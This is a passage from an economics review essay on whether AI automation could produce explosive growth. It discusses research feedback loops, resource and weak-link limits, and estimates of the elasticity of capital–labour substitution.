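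Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These odds are rough judgements, but their order makes sense because improving software, unlike building another chip factory, requires new ideas.

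Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure whether the software loop is already strong enough. They hold computing power fixed and ask whether better AI models speed up research by enough to produce still better models at a rising pace. The answer depends on three numbers multiplied together:

- the return to research, which they put at 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year while research staff and computing for experiments have also about tripled;
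- the response of AI capabilities to more efficient algorithms, for which they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. On their estimate of 6.5, a tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points;
- the increase in research effort that comes from each extra point on the index, which nobody has measured well.

The product exceeds 1 if each point adds at least 15 per cent to research effort. Seven points would then roughly triple research effort, which is the increase that has kept efficiency tripling so far.

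For a rough comparison, they take the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies in 2025 had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, but in 2026 Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the effect was growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining over those months, but weak evidence about the next few years.

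Fixed computing power may matter more than the calculation allows. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) names training data and computing power for experiments as the inputs most likely to slow the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues add that many past improvements in algorithms helped mainly in larger training runs. If that continues, a sudden improvement in algorithms would have little effect until companies had built more data centres.

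An acceleration in AI research might also fail to reach the wider economy. AI could become excellent at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and still improve slowly at the work that produces most of national income. Algorithmic progress would then speed up without speeding up economic growth.

### Land, energy and minerals

In all of these models, the economy can make more of whatever it needs. A common objection is that growth must stop when land, minerals and sunlight run short, since the economy cannot make more of them.

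Suppose machines have replaced workers, and output depends on machines and a fixed amount of land, W:

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}\,W^{1-\alpha}$$

The exponent α is the share of income that goes to inputs that investment can increase, and the rest goes to landowners. Because land does not grow, output grows at the rate

$$g_Y = g_A + \alpha\,g_K$$

In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so we can replace g_K with g_Y and solve:

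$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha}$$

Today investment can increase capital but not labour, so α is about 0.33, and technical progress of 1 per cent a year produces growth of about 1.5 per cent. If machines take over labour's share as well, and land keeps 5 per cent, α is 0.95 and the same progress produces growth of 20 per cent. The result is sensitive to land's share. If land kept 10 per cent, growth would be only 10 per cent.

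With land in the model, steady technical progress gives fast growth at a constant rate, and without technical progress growth eventually stops. Trammell and Korinek call the loss of acceleration a technicality when α is close to 1, and the figures are consistent with that. With land's share at 5 per cent, each doubling of machines lowers output per machine by only 3.4 per cent. The economy with 15 per cent growth and fixed A would still be growing by 9 per cent after its machines had multiplied a thousandfold, and they could multiply about a trillionfold before growth ended. If machines also do research, a capital share of 0.95 meets the condition for acceleration whenever λ/β is above 0.05.

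Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that less than 5 per cent of income goes to natural resources and that this share is not noticeably rising. Sunlight brings the Earth more than 5,000 times as much energy as people use. The rare-earth metals in electronics are spread thinly through the Earth's crust, so industry could keep extracting them if it had enough energy.

This argument is weak because it assumes that land's share of income stays at 5 per cent however scarce land becomes. If a resource is a gross complement to everything else, its share rises as the rest of the economy grows, and output reaches a ceiling. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a resource share of 5 per cent today, the ceiling is 20 times today's output. By the time output was ten times today's, the owners of the resource would receive half of all income.

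Resources' low share today doesn't settle which case is right either. Estimates of how easily firms can replace energy with other inputs are well below 1 over short periods and higher over longer ones. Trammell and Korinek infer that the share has stayed low only because people have kept finding ways to get more from each unit of resources. If a strict complement limits output, long-run growth can be no faster than the growth in output per unit of that complement. Even with full automation, growth would eventually slow if β exceeded λ.

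Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise physical limits seldom say how much growth those limits would allow. The limit in the example just given would allow quite a lot. At 30 per cent a year, output takes over 11 years to grow twentyfold. Growth would slow near the ceiling, but the economy could still grow explosively for years before the resource stopped it. Physical limits are therefore a much stronger objection to growth that lasts for centuries than to a takeoff.

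### Whether people would keep saving

So far the saving rate has been held fixed. But people who are getting rich quickly might prefer to spend, and if they stopped saving, capital would stop growing however productive it was.

Trammell and Korinek reply with the choice that an investor faces. A unit of output can go on consumption now, or into a machine that pays for more consumption later. When the investor has no reason to shift spending either way, consumption grows at the rate

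$$g_c = \frac{r - \delta}{\eta}$$

Here r is the interest rate, which equals the return on a machine, A − d. The discount rate δ (delta) measures impatience, and η (eta) measures how strongly people prefer smooth consumption over time. A high η means people want to spend some of their future wealth now, so they save less.

If A keeps rising, so does r. With δ and η fixed, the planned growth rate of consumption then rises without limit, and people can achieve this only by continuing to invest. The saving rate may fall, but not by enough to cancel the effect of better machines. In one example, the discount rate is 2 per cent, depreciation is 5 per cent and η is 5, which means people strongly prefer smooth consumption. If A is permanently 1, they save about 24 per cent of output and the economy grows by about 19 per cent a year. If A is permanently 4, they save only 21 per cent, but the economy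 grows by about 79 per cent a year.

The reply fails if η rises quickly enough as people grow richer, so that they become too satisfied with what they have for even an enormous return to persuade them to put off consumption. Trammell and Korinek accept that this is logically possible. A more practical problem is that r has to be the return investors keep. If a government taxed away most of the return, or investors feared that it would, saving could stay low even if tastes did not change.

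### Costly hardware, regulation and slow deployment

Automation can be technically possible but still arrive too slowly or cost too much. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth and find none decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against high confidence in that figure.

Their case depends partly on the cost of an AI worker. In a model without technical progress, they calculate that growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if the chips and electricity for one AI worker cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. At a saving rate of 20 per cent, the limit is about $15,000. They estimated that the actual cost was also about $15,000, using chip prices of the time and a middling guess at how much computing the brain does.

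If the brain does ten times as much computation, the cost is about $150,000, and they concede explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. But the price of computing has halved roughly every two and a half years, and at that rate a tenfold fall would take a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out robots. Industrial robot systems for jobs such as welding cost around $100,000 each, so replacing manual workers would be much more expensive unless mass production brought the price down.

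Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth. They expect something closer to arms control, which has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it, than to the rules on nuclear power. In their view, governments could restrict the training of advanced AI because it takes huge, visible data centres, and a frightening accident could make them willing to do so. But the economic and military rewards are so large that governments would find it hard to hold each other back, and training a given model gets cheaper every year, so enforcement would require more and more surveillance.

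Their historical example is England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s. This is evidence that a country cannot easily keep a valuable technology from its rivals, but much weaker evidence about whether voters can keep one out of their own town. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They argue that if progress depends on ever more computing, even small obstacles to using AI reduce the revenue that pays for the next round of investment.

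Delay matters because explosive growth is defined by how fast output grows. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a lag of a few years between paying for AI workers and having them ready lowers the growth rate only slightly. Slow adoption across the whole economy would lower it more. If output rises a hundredfold, growth averages 30 per cent a year over about 17.5 years, but less than 10 per cent over 50. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that they cannot decisively rule out such long delays.

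## Tasks that machines cannot do and the limits they set

In practice, firms replace people one task at a time, but most of the models so far treat labour as a single input that machines can replace more or less easily. In the task view of production, output requires many tasks, such as ploughing, welding, bookkeeping and looking after patients. For each task, a firm uses people or machines, whichever cost less, and automation moves a task from people to machines.

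Machines may become very good at most tasks, but a few may still need people. Those few limit total output if doing more of the other tasks cannot make up for them. Economists call such tasks weak links. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer, who in 1993 described production as a series of steps, any of which can fail. He named his theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

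### Three kinds of substitution

In a task model, "substitution" can mean three things, and their elasticities can differ widely in the same economy:

- Substitution within a task means using a machine instead of a person to do it. Once a machine can plough, a farmer can exchange ploughmen for machines at a fixed rate, so the two are perfect substitutes.
- Substitution between tasks means making up for less of one task with more of another. Extra ploughing hardly compensates for a missing harvest, so the elasticity between these two tasks is low. We can write it ε (epsilon).
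- Substitution in the economy as a whole is σ, the elasticity between capital and labour used in earlier sections. It depends on ε and on which tasks machines can do.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that σ is higher than ε because firms hand more tasks to machines when wages rise. If machines always did the same tasks, σ would equal ε.

The elasticity can also change as automation spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026) models firms that pay a fixed cost to train an AI system for a task and a running cost to use it, so large firms automate first. Using figures for computer vision, the model projects that 23 per cent of firms, employing 60 per cent of workers, will have automated by 2035. As automation spreads in the model, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI falls from above 1 to below 1, and the labour share falls and then recovers.

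An economy whose tasks are strong complements can still become capital-driven if machines can do every task. Suppose output requires 100 tasks. With 1,000 machines, the economy can put 10 on each task, and with 2,000 it can put 20. The amount of each task done doubles, so output doubles too, whatever the value of ε. This is the AK economy again, and it keeps growing if saving exceeds wear. Ray and Mookherjee's robot industry works the same way.

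### How much partial automation can add

Now suppose that people do all 100 tasks to begin with, that the tasks are equally important, and that ε is 0.5. There are 1,000 workers, 10 on each task. At this elasticity, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task, y:

$$Y = \left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\frac{1}{y_i}\right)^{-1}$$

If machines do half of the tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, half of the terms in the sum disappear and output doubles. The 500 workers who used to do those tasks can then join the other 500, which puts 20 people on each remaining task and doubles output again. Output is now four times its original level, and no further improvement in the machines can raise it.

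If machines do 90 of the 100 tasks, output rises tenfold because the other terms disappear, and tenfold again because each remaining task has ten times as many workers. The ceiling is therefore 100 times the original output. If m is the fraction of tasks that machines do, the general formula is

$$\frac{Y_{\max}}{Y_0} = \left(\frac{1}{1-m}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

| Tasks that machines do | Ceiling if ε = 0.2 | Ceiling if ε = 0.3 | Ceiling if ε = 0.5 |
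|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 18 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 316 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | none | none | none |

The ceiling matters even if machines' productivity is finite. With half the tasks automated and ε at 0.5, machines that do ten times as much of each automated task as people did would raise output 3.3-fold, while machines that do a hundred times as much would raise it only 3.9-fold.

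Still, some of these limits, like the resource limits discussed earlier, are high enough to allow years of explosive growth if machines took over tasks quickly. The case for slow growth must therefore depend on the pace of automation as well as on the limits.

In the example, automation raises wages as long as some tasks still need workers. Machine work is free, so all income goes to workers, and wages rise fourfold when half the tasks are automated and a hundredfold when 90 per cent are. Once machines can do every task, nobody will pay a worker more than the cost of a machine that does the same work. Jones makes a similar distinction between jobs. Automating three quarters of a radiologist's tasks can raise radiologists' pay, but a self-driving car takes over all of an Uber driver's tasks and lowers the driver's pay.

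### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why progress in some industries can do little for overall growth, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. When an industry becomes more productive, its prices fall. If customers buy only a little more, they spend a smaller share of their income on its products. Industries that improve slowly then receive a growing share of total spending, and the growth of the whole economy slows towards theirs.

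In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the idea to AI. They conclude that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, machines gradually take over tasks, and the remaining tasks can hold growth back for a long time. Explosive growth is still possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

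Computers are a good test, because no other machine has improved so much. Their share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom, but Jones and Tonetti find that it has since fallen to 3 per cent. Computer prices have fallen faster than their use has grown, as one would expect if ε is below 1.

If better machines earn a smaller share of income, it is puzzling that capital's overall share has not shrunk. Benjamin Jones worked on this puzzle with Xiaojie Liu. Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, describe a "tug of war" between two kinds of progress. Better machines at tasks that machines already do lower the capital share, and machines taking over new tasks raise it. In their model the capital share is simply m/Z, where Z is an index of how productive the machines are. When m and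 Z rise at the same rate, the capital share stays constant, and output per person grows at the rate

$$g = \frac{x}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With ε at 0.5, machines need to take over only 1 per cent of those tasks a year to produce growth of 2 per cent.

The model reconciles automation with the steady growth of the past 150 years. All its technical progress is in machines, but that progress makes workers more productive by concentrating them on fewer tasks. In the aggregate statistics, it looks just like the labour-augmenting progress of the textbook model.

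Jones and Liu also note that rich countries have kept investing a large share of income in information technology, which suggests that computers keep taking on new tasks. The falling American income share implies that these new tasks have not fully offset falling prices since 2000.

### Information and "stuff"

Nordhaus uses "stuff" to mean everything other than information, including labour, energy and natural resources. He calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. He concludes that even progress this fast eventually stops mattering if information is a poor substitute for stuff in both consumption and production, because almost all spending then goes on things that cheaper computing does not improve.

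If consumers switch readily to whatever becomes cheap, the cost disease reverses, which Nordhaus calls "cost euphoria". In his example, an economy produces only information and handicrafts, and productivity grows by 20 per cent a year in information and not at all in handicrafts. Consumers initially spend 5 per cent of their money on information, so consumption grows by about 1 per cent a year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two goods is 0.5, information's share of spending falls to about 1.2 per cent after 16 years, and growth falls to a quarter of a per cent. If the elasticity is 2, the share rises to half over the same period, and growth rises to about 10 per cent.

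With an elasticity of 2, growth continues to rise towards 20 per cent but cannot exceed it, because consumption growth is a weighted average of the two sectors' growth rates. Consumers can give the faster sector more weight, but this does not make that sector grow any faster. Nordhaus therefore holds that substitution on the demand side alone cannot produce a singularity.

The supply side has no such limit, because firms can invest part of their output in more information capital. This capital keeps getting cheaper, and if it can easily replace other inputs, it will eventually account for most production.

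The result assumes a fixed division between information and stuff, but AI could shift it. A lorry driver's work counts as stuff until software can drive the lorry. Poor substitution between the two therefore prevents a singularity only while computers cannot do a substantial part of production. Even if computers could do all the labour, production would still need energy and materials, which could impose the kind of resource ceiling discussed earlier.

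### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much automation has contributed to American growth. They use official statistics for private business from 1950 to 2023, for agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and for computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017. They set ε at 0.3, because σ must be at least as high as ε and most estimates of σ are below 1.

Official statistics do not record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search the literature on each industry. For each sector, the tool listed tasks that were essential in 1950, still are, and could in principle be done by people, then estimated how far machines had taken over each one at roughly ten-year intervals. By these estimates, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per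 cent in 2023. On average, they took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. In the computer industry, the rate was 4.2 per cent.

The switch from a person to a machine adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the person would have. Jones and Tonetti therefore split TFP growth into a baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and any other sources, and a boost from machines:

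$$\text{TFP growth} = \text{baseline} + \text{capital share} \times \text{machines' lead}$$

Machines' lead is the number of percentage points a year by which machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti calculate the baseline from the growth of labour-augmenting technology in private business, which was 2.3 per cent a year. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks explains x/(1 − ε) = 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1. With a capital share of 35 per cent, machines' lead must then be about 3.6 points to account for TFP growth of 1.2 per cent.

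Jones and Tonetti calculate that private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its TFP growth if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but those tasks would have mattered less and less. TFP is only part of economic growth, and a seminar summary from Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past economic growth as a whole to automation.

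These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines actually took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the baseline would be 1.1 per cent instead of −0.1, and the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The finding that machines drove growth would then have almost no support. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "key 'weak link' in our results so far".

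Another problem is that the list of tasks includes only work that already existed in 1950, which people have had seventy years to automate. Jones and Tonetti treat newer kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks, but if much of that newer work still needs people, the figure of 81 per cent is too high.

### An explosion in slow motion

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines did some of today's work for nothing. If everything else stays the same and the work's share of income is v, output rises by a factor of

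$$\left(\frac{1}{1-v}\right)^{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

Software is about 2 per cent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2 per cent if ε, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, and by 0.9 per cent if it is 0.3. If cognitive work is a third of GDP, automating all of it would add about 50 per cent with ε at 0.5 and 19 per cent with ε at 0.3. In a newer calculation, Jones assumes cognitive work makes up half of all inputs and also gets a gain of 19 per cent (reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). The formula gives the same result if ε is 0.2.

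The exponent here is smaller than in the formula for the ceiling because this calculation assumes that nobody changes jobs. If all the displaced workers moved into the remaining human tasks and were as productive as the people already there, the gain from automating a third of GDP at ε of 0.3 would be about 48 per cent. Not all of them could do so, but the 19 per cent estimate leaves out any benefit from the work they do next.

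In the full simulation, output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti run it with machines improving either as fast as they have in private business since 1950 or, across the whole economy, as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | At private business's pace | At the computer industry's pace |
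|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% a year in 2075 | 9.6% a year in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The figures have changed between versions. At private business's pace, income in 2060 was 19 per cent above trend in the January draft and about 15 per cent above in Jones's May slides. At the computer industry's pace, projected growth in 2040 rose from 9.6 per cent in the March version to 13 per cent in May. In every version, growth accelerates slowly at first, even when it later explodes.

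The simulation has three possible endings. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the intermediate case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. At private business's pace, growth follows nearly the same path in all three cases for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth statistics during that time which ending to expect.

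Whether growth explodes in the in-between case depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi):

$$\Phi \approx \frac{g_{\text{people}} + \dfrac{x}{1-\varepsilon}}{g_Y}$$

The numerator of Φ is people's own improvement plus the gain from concentrating them on fewer tasks, and the denominator is the initial growth of total output, about 3 per cent. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Φ is about 2 at the computer industry's pace and 0.95 at private business's pace. In the business-as-usual simulation, where Φ is 0.95 and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, growth does not explode, but it very slowly approaches 19 per cent a year, many times today's rate.

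### If machines can do the rest

The long-run forecast is very sensitive to ε. With x still at 1.7 per cent, the formula gives Φ of about 1.3 when ε is 0.5, so growth would explode even at the historical pace of automation. When ε is 0.2, Φ is about 0.88 and growth settles at about 7 per cent a year.

The elasticity of substitution matters just as much over shorter periods. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* summarises a calculation in which AI increases the remote workforce a thousandfold. Output rises about 300-fold if the elasticity between remote and other tasks is 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold if it is 0.5. The value of 10 is an optimistic guess based on the shift to working from home during the pandemic. That shift is weak evidence for it, because it mainly showed that people could do the same tasks somewhere else.

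Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones and Tonetti, argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. This is true in Jones and Tonetti's model, where full automation removes the ceiling at any value of ε. Jones agrees that growth can accelerate once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. How soon that will happen remains in dispute.

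If the human share of tasks kept falling at its historical rate of 1.7 per cent a year, it would take more than 170 years to go from 19 per cent to 1 per cent. At the computer industry's rate, it would take 70 years. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. For the human share to fall that far between 2023 and 2030, machines would have to take over tasks about 25 times as fast as they have since 1950.

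A break of that size is conceivable, because firms used to need a different machine for each task, and a robot that could learn any job would take over many tasks at once. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show such a break. But Bayesian Investor relies mainly on AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks, and largely assumes that physical work will follow. Self-driving cars are a reason to doubt that assumption. Jones points out that driverless cars completed a desert race in 2005, and more than 20 years later automation of driving is still spreading slowly.

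Growth also depends on which tasks machines fail to take over. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep caring for patients with dementia, teaching kindergarten and playing professional sport for decades. Bayesian Investor replies that an expanding industrial empire needs none of these. Trammell and Korinek's two-sector model supports this reply, because its capital stock keeps growing even though its consumer sector still needs workers. Rewiring an old building, another of Jones and Tonetti's examples, is harder to dismiss. If building and repairing factories, mines and power stations still takes electricians, the number of electricians limits how fast machines can multiply.

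## What estimates of capital–labour substitution show

In the CES model, capital-driven growth requires σ above 1, so the most direct warning of a takeoff would be a measured rise in σ. Nordhaus included this among his tests. Economists have been estimating σ for about sixty years, and most of their estimates are below 1. But σ describes how firms would respond if only prices changed. In real economies prices and technology change together, which makes σ hard to measure and even harder to use as a warning.

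### Working back from prices and incomes

The usual method compares the division of income with the prices of labour and capital. If firms choose the cheapest mix of the two, the CES function implies

$$\ln\frac{\text{capital share}}{\text{labour share}} = \text{constant} + (\sigma - 1)\ln\frac{w}{r}$$

where w is the wage and r now stands for the price of renting a machine for a year. An economist can collect these figures for many years, industries or countries and fit a straight line through them. The slope of the line is σ − 1. If it is −0.5, then σ is 0.5, and a 10 per cent rise in wages relative to machine rents lowers capital's income by about 5 per cent relative to labour's. A positive slope means that σ is above 1.

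Other studies relate the ratio of capital to labour to the same prices, which gives a slope of σ itself. Some use only one price, and compare output per worker with the wage, or output per machine with the rent. All these versions should give the same answer in theory, but *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) finds that estimates from machine rents average 0.4 and estimates from wages about twice that. Machine rents are also hard to measure because most firms own their machines, so economists have to calculate a rent from the purchase price, the return that investors require and the rate of depreciation.

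### Two economies with the same history

The constant in the equation is constant only if technology improves capital and labour at the same rate. Otherwise the equation needs another term:

$$\ln\frac{\text{capital share}}{\text{labour share}} = \text{constant} + (\sigma - 1)\left[\ln\frac{w}{r} + \ln\frac{A}{B}\right]$$

As before, A is the productivity of capital and B is the productivity of labour. Economists call a change in A/B biased technical change, and nobody can observe it directly. If A/B changes at the same time as relative prices, the fitted line reflects both that change and σ.

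Better statistics would not solve this problem. In *Measurement of the Elasticity of Factor Substitution and Bias of Technical Change*, Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved that a history of output, inputs and their marginal products is not enough to determine σ, because different values of σ fit any such history equally well if each is paired with a different bias in technical change.

For example, suppose that over a few decades an economy's workforce stays the same, its output and capital stock both double, and the capital share rises from a third to 40 per cent. Wages have then risen by 80 per cent and machine rents by 20 per cent. The normalised CES function fits all of these figures exactly with σ at 0.5, and just as exactly with σ at 2:

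| | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the productivity of capital, A | −17% | +44% |
| Change in the productivity of labour, B | +122% | +62% |
| Rise in output if the number of machines then grows tenfold | 56% | 248% |
| Capital share after that | 6% | 68% |

The capital share can rise whether σ is 0.5 or 2. If σ is 0.5, the scarce input earns a larger share, and machines have become scarce because technology has made workers so much more productive. If σ is 2, the plentiful input earns a larger share, and technology and investment have made capital more plentiful. The two economies have very different prospects if investment continues without new technology. An economist who assumed that A/B had not changed would calculate a σ of 1.7, which is wrong in both cases.

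One way to estimate σ is to assume that the bias of technology follows a simple path, such as a steady trend. *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* (León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman, 2010) tested this approach on simulated economies with a known σ. It found that economists can recover σ under some conditions, most reliably by estimating the production function together with the equations for input prices. The approach is useful for studying the past, but AI might change the bias of technology suddenly. Economists who assumed a steady trend could then mistake the break for a change in σ, or miss a real change in σ.

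### Three thousand estimates

Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 published studies. The average is 0.9 if each study counts equally, which makes the Cobb-Douglas value of 1 look like a good approximation. About a fifth of the estimates are above 1.

Gechert and colleagues argue that publication bias has inflated this average. A researcher who gets an elasticity below zero, which makes no sense, will usually try another specification, but will report an estimate that is too high by the same amount because it looks plausible. Noisier studies produce more errors in both directions, but only the high ones are reported, so these studies should report higher values. On average, an estimate whose standard error is larger by 0.1 is indeed higher by about 0.09. Extending this relationship back to a standard error of zero gives an average σ of 0.5. Suspiciously, 30 estimates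 also fall just above the conventional threshold for statistical significance and only 9 just below it.

The average falls further, to 0.3, when Gechert and colleagues give more weight to the methods they consider best. The upper end of their 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.6. Most of this reduction comes from preferring comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, and from using the price of capital as well as wages. In a 2008 survey, Robert Chirinko had already set out the case against comparing countries. Countries differ in many ways that the estimates leave out, and there are few price differences between them to learn from.

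The figure of 0.5 is fairly solid, because several corrections give values between about 0.4 and 0.55, although one gives 0.3. The lower figure depends more on judgement, and Gechert and colleagues acknowledge that researchers will disagree about best practice. Averaging cannot remove an error that most studies share, so the identification problem remains. Studies with different assumptions about technical change report similar elasticities, which is somewhat reassuring.

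### From one factory to all of manufacturing

A more convincing solution is to find wage differences unrelated to the bias of technology. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, compare American factories in places with different local wages. Wages might be high in a city because its factories have better technology, which would bring the problem back. So they also make the comparison using only wage differences predicted from other causes, such as a pleasant climate or the local effects of national changes in industry.

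They find that σ within a factory is roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Manufacturing as a whole can substitute more easily than a single factory, because a rise in wages raises costs most at factories that employ many workers for each machine. Those factories have to raise their prices, and some of their customers move to more automated competitors. In the simplest version of the model,

$$\sigma_{\text{industry}} = (1-\chi)\,\sigma_{\text{factory}} + \chi\, e$$

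where e measures how readily customers switch between factories' products. The weight χ (chi) is zero if all factories use the same mix of capital and labour, and 1 if each uses only capital or only labour. With σ at 0.4 within factories, e at 4 and χ at 0.05, which are invented numbers, σ for the industry is 0.58.

Oberfield and Raval estimate that σ for US manufacturing is between 0.5 and 0.7, with about a third of it coming from customers switching between producers. Allowing firms to choose different technologies when wages change could raise the figure, but not above 1. The estimate fell slightly between 1972 and 2007, as computers spread through American factories. This is the best evidence available on past values of σ because it deals with the identification problem directly, but it covers only one sector of one country.

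### Cheaper machines and labour's falling share

The best-known estimate of σ above 1 is 1.25, from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman's 2014 study of why labour's share of income had fallen around the world. They proposed that investment goods had become cheaper and firms had used them to replace workers. Cheaper investment goods lower r and so raise w/r, which raises the capital share only if σ is above 1. They estimated σ by comparing changes in the price of capital across countries. Thomas Piketty's explanation, that capital had accumulated faster than income, also needs a σ above 1, and he put it between 1.3 and 1.6.

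Andrew Glover and Jacob Short replied in 2020 that estimation biases had made Karabarbounis and Neiman's figure too high, and that capital accumulation could not explain the fall in the labour share. The meta-analysis also gives a reason to doubt that figure, since studies that compare countries tend to report higher elasticities than studies that compare industries. If wages are high in the same countries where firms are efficient, for example, differences in technology can distort the cross-country estimate of σ.

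Oberfield and Raval use their own estimate of σ to work out why labour's share of income fell in US manufacturing. They calculate that biased technical change alone would have lowered it by 20 percentage points between 1970 and 2010. Labour also became more expensive relative to capital, which offset part of the fall, as one would expect with σ below 1. The fall accelerated after 2000, but the effect of prices hardly changed, so cheaper capital does not explain the timing well. On this account, capital's share rose because technology changed what machines were used for, while σ stayed low.

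### Software

A single σ for all capital could hide large differences between kinds of capital. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Aum and Shin (2024) use data on Korean firms and establishments to estimate separate elasticities for equipment and software. To deal with the identification problem, they too use wage differences with causes unrelated to the firms' own technology. They estimate an elasticity of 0.6 between equipment and labour, close to Oberfield and Raval's figure, but 1.6 between software and labour. By their calculation, the rise of software explains two thirds of the fall in Korea's labour share between 1990 and 2018. Half of that effect comes from firms replacing workers and half from firms charging higher prices relative to costs.

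A preliminary paper with the same title, *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), reaches a different conclusion. It uses average changes over 1998–2007 and 2011–2019 in nine industries in eleven European countries and the United States, and estimates an elasticity of 0.54 between capital and labour. The elasticity with all other inputs is 0.82 for information and communications technology (ICT), which includes computers, communications equipment and software, and 0.39 for software alone. *Our AI work* (Haskel, 2026) describes past ICT as not very substitutable for labour as a whole. It may still replace some types of worker more easily than others.

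When a firm uses more than two inputs, buying more of one may also change its use of the others. Bontadini and colleagues therefore also calculate Morishima elasticities, which measure how the ratio of two inputs changes when the price of one changes and the firm readjusts all its inputs. As with σ, an input that becomes cheaper gains income relative to the other only if the elasticity is above 1. For labour and ICT, the elasticity is 0.59 when the price of ICT changes, so a 10 per cent fall in that price raises labour's income by about 4 per cent relative to ICT's. None of the Morishima elasticities between labour and the three kinds of capital exceeds 1.

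In one of their simulations, the price of ICT falls by 10 per cent a year, and ICT's share of costs falls to zero within 30 years while labour's share rises. The direction of these changes follows from the estimates, but the fall to zero should not be taken literally, because the model changes each share by a fixed amount every year and any falling share eventually reaches zero.

The two papers measure slightly different things. Aum and Shin estimate how easily software replaces workers, while Bontadini and colleagues' figure of 0.39 measures how easily it replaces workers and all other capital together. Bontadini and colleagues also assume that the bias of technology is steady within each period, and they exclude the information and communications industry, where software might replace labour most easily. They warn that official statistics miss much of the improvement in AI and treat many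 cloud services as running costs instead of capital, which probably makes their elasticities too low. Aum and Shin handle the identification problem better, but their result comes from one country, and few other studies separate software from equipment.

If Aum and Shin are right, σ for capital as a whole could rise simply because software makes up more of it. That rise might not be enough for a takeoff. In the earlier example with a saving rate of 25 per cent, capital would still have to become almost seven times as productive as it is today for growth to sustain itself, even if all capital had an elasticity of 1.6.

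### How much the past says about AI

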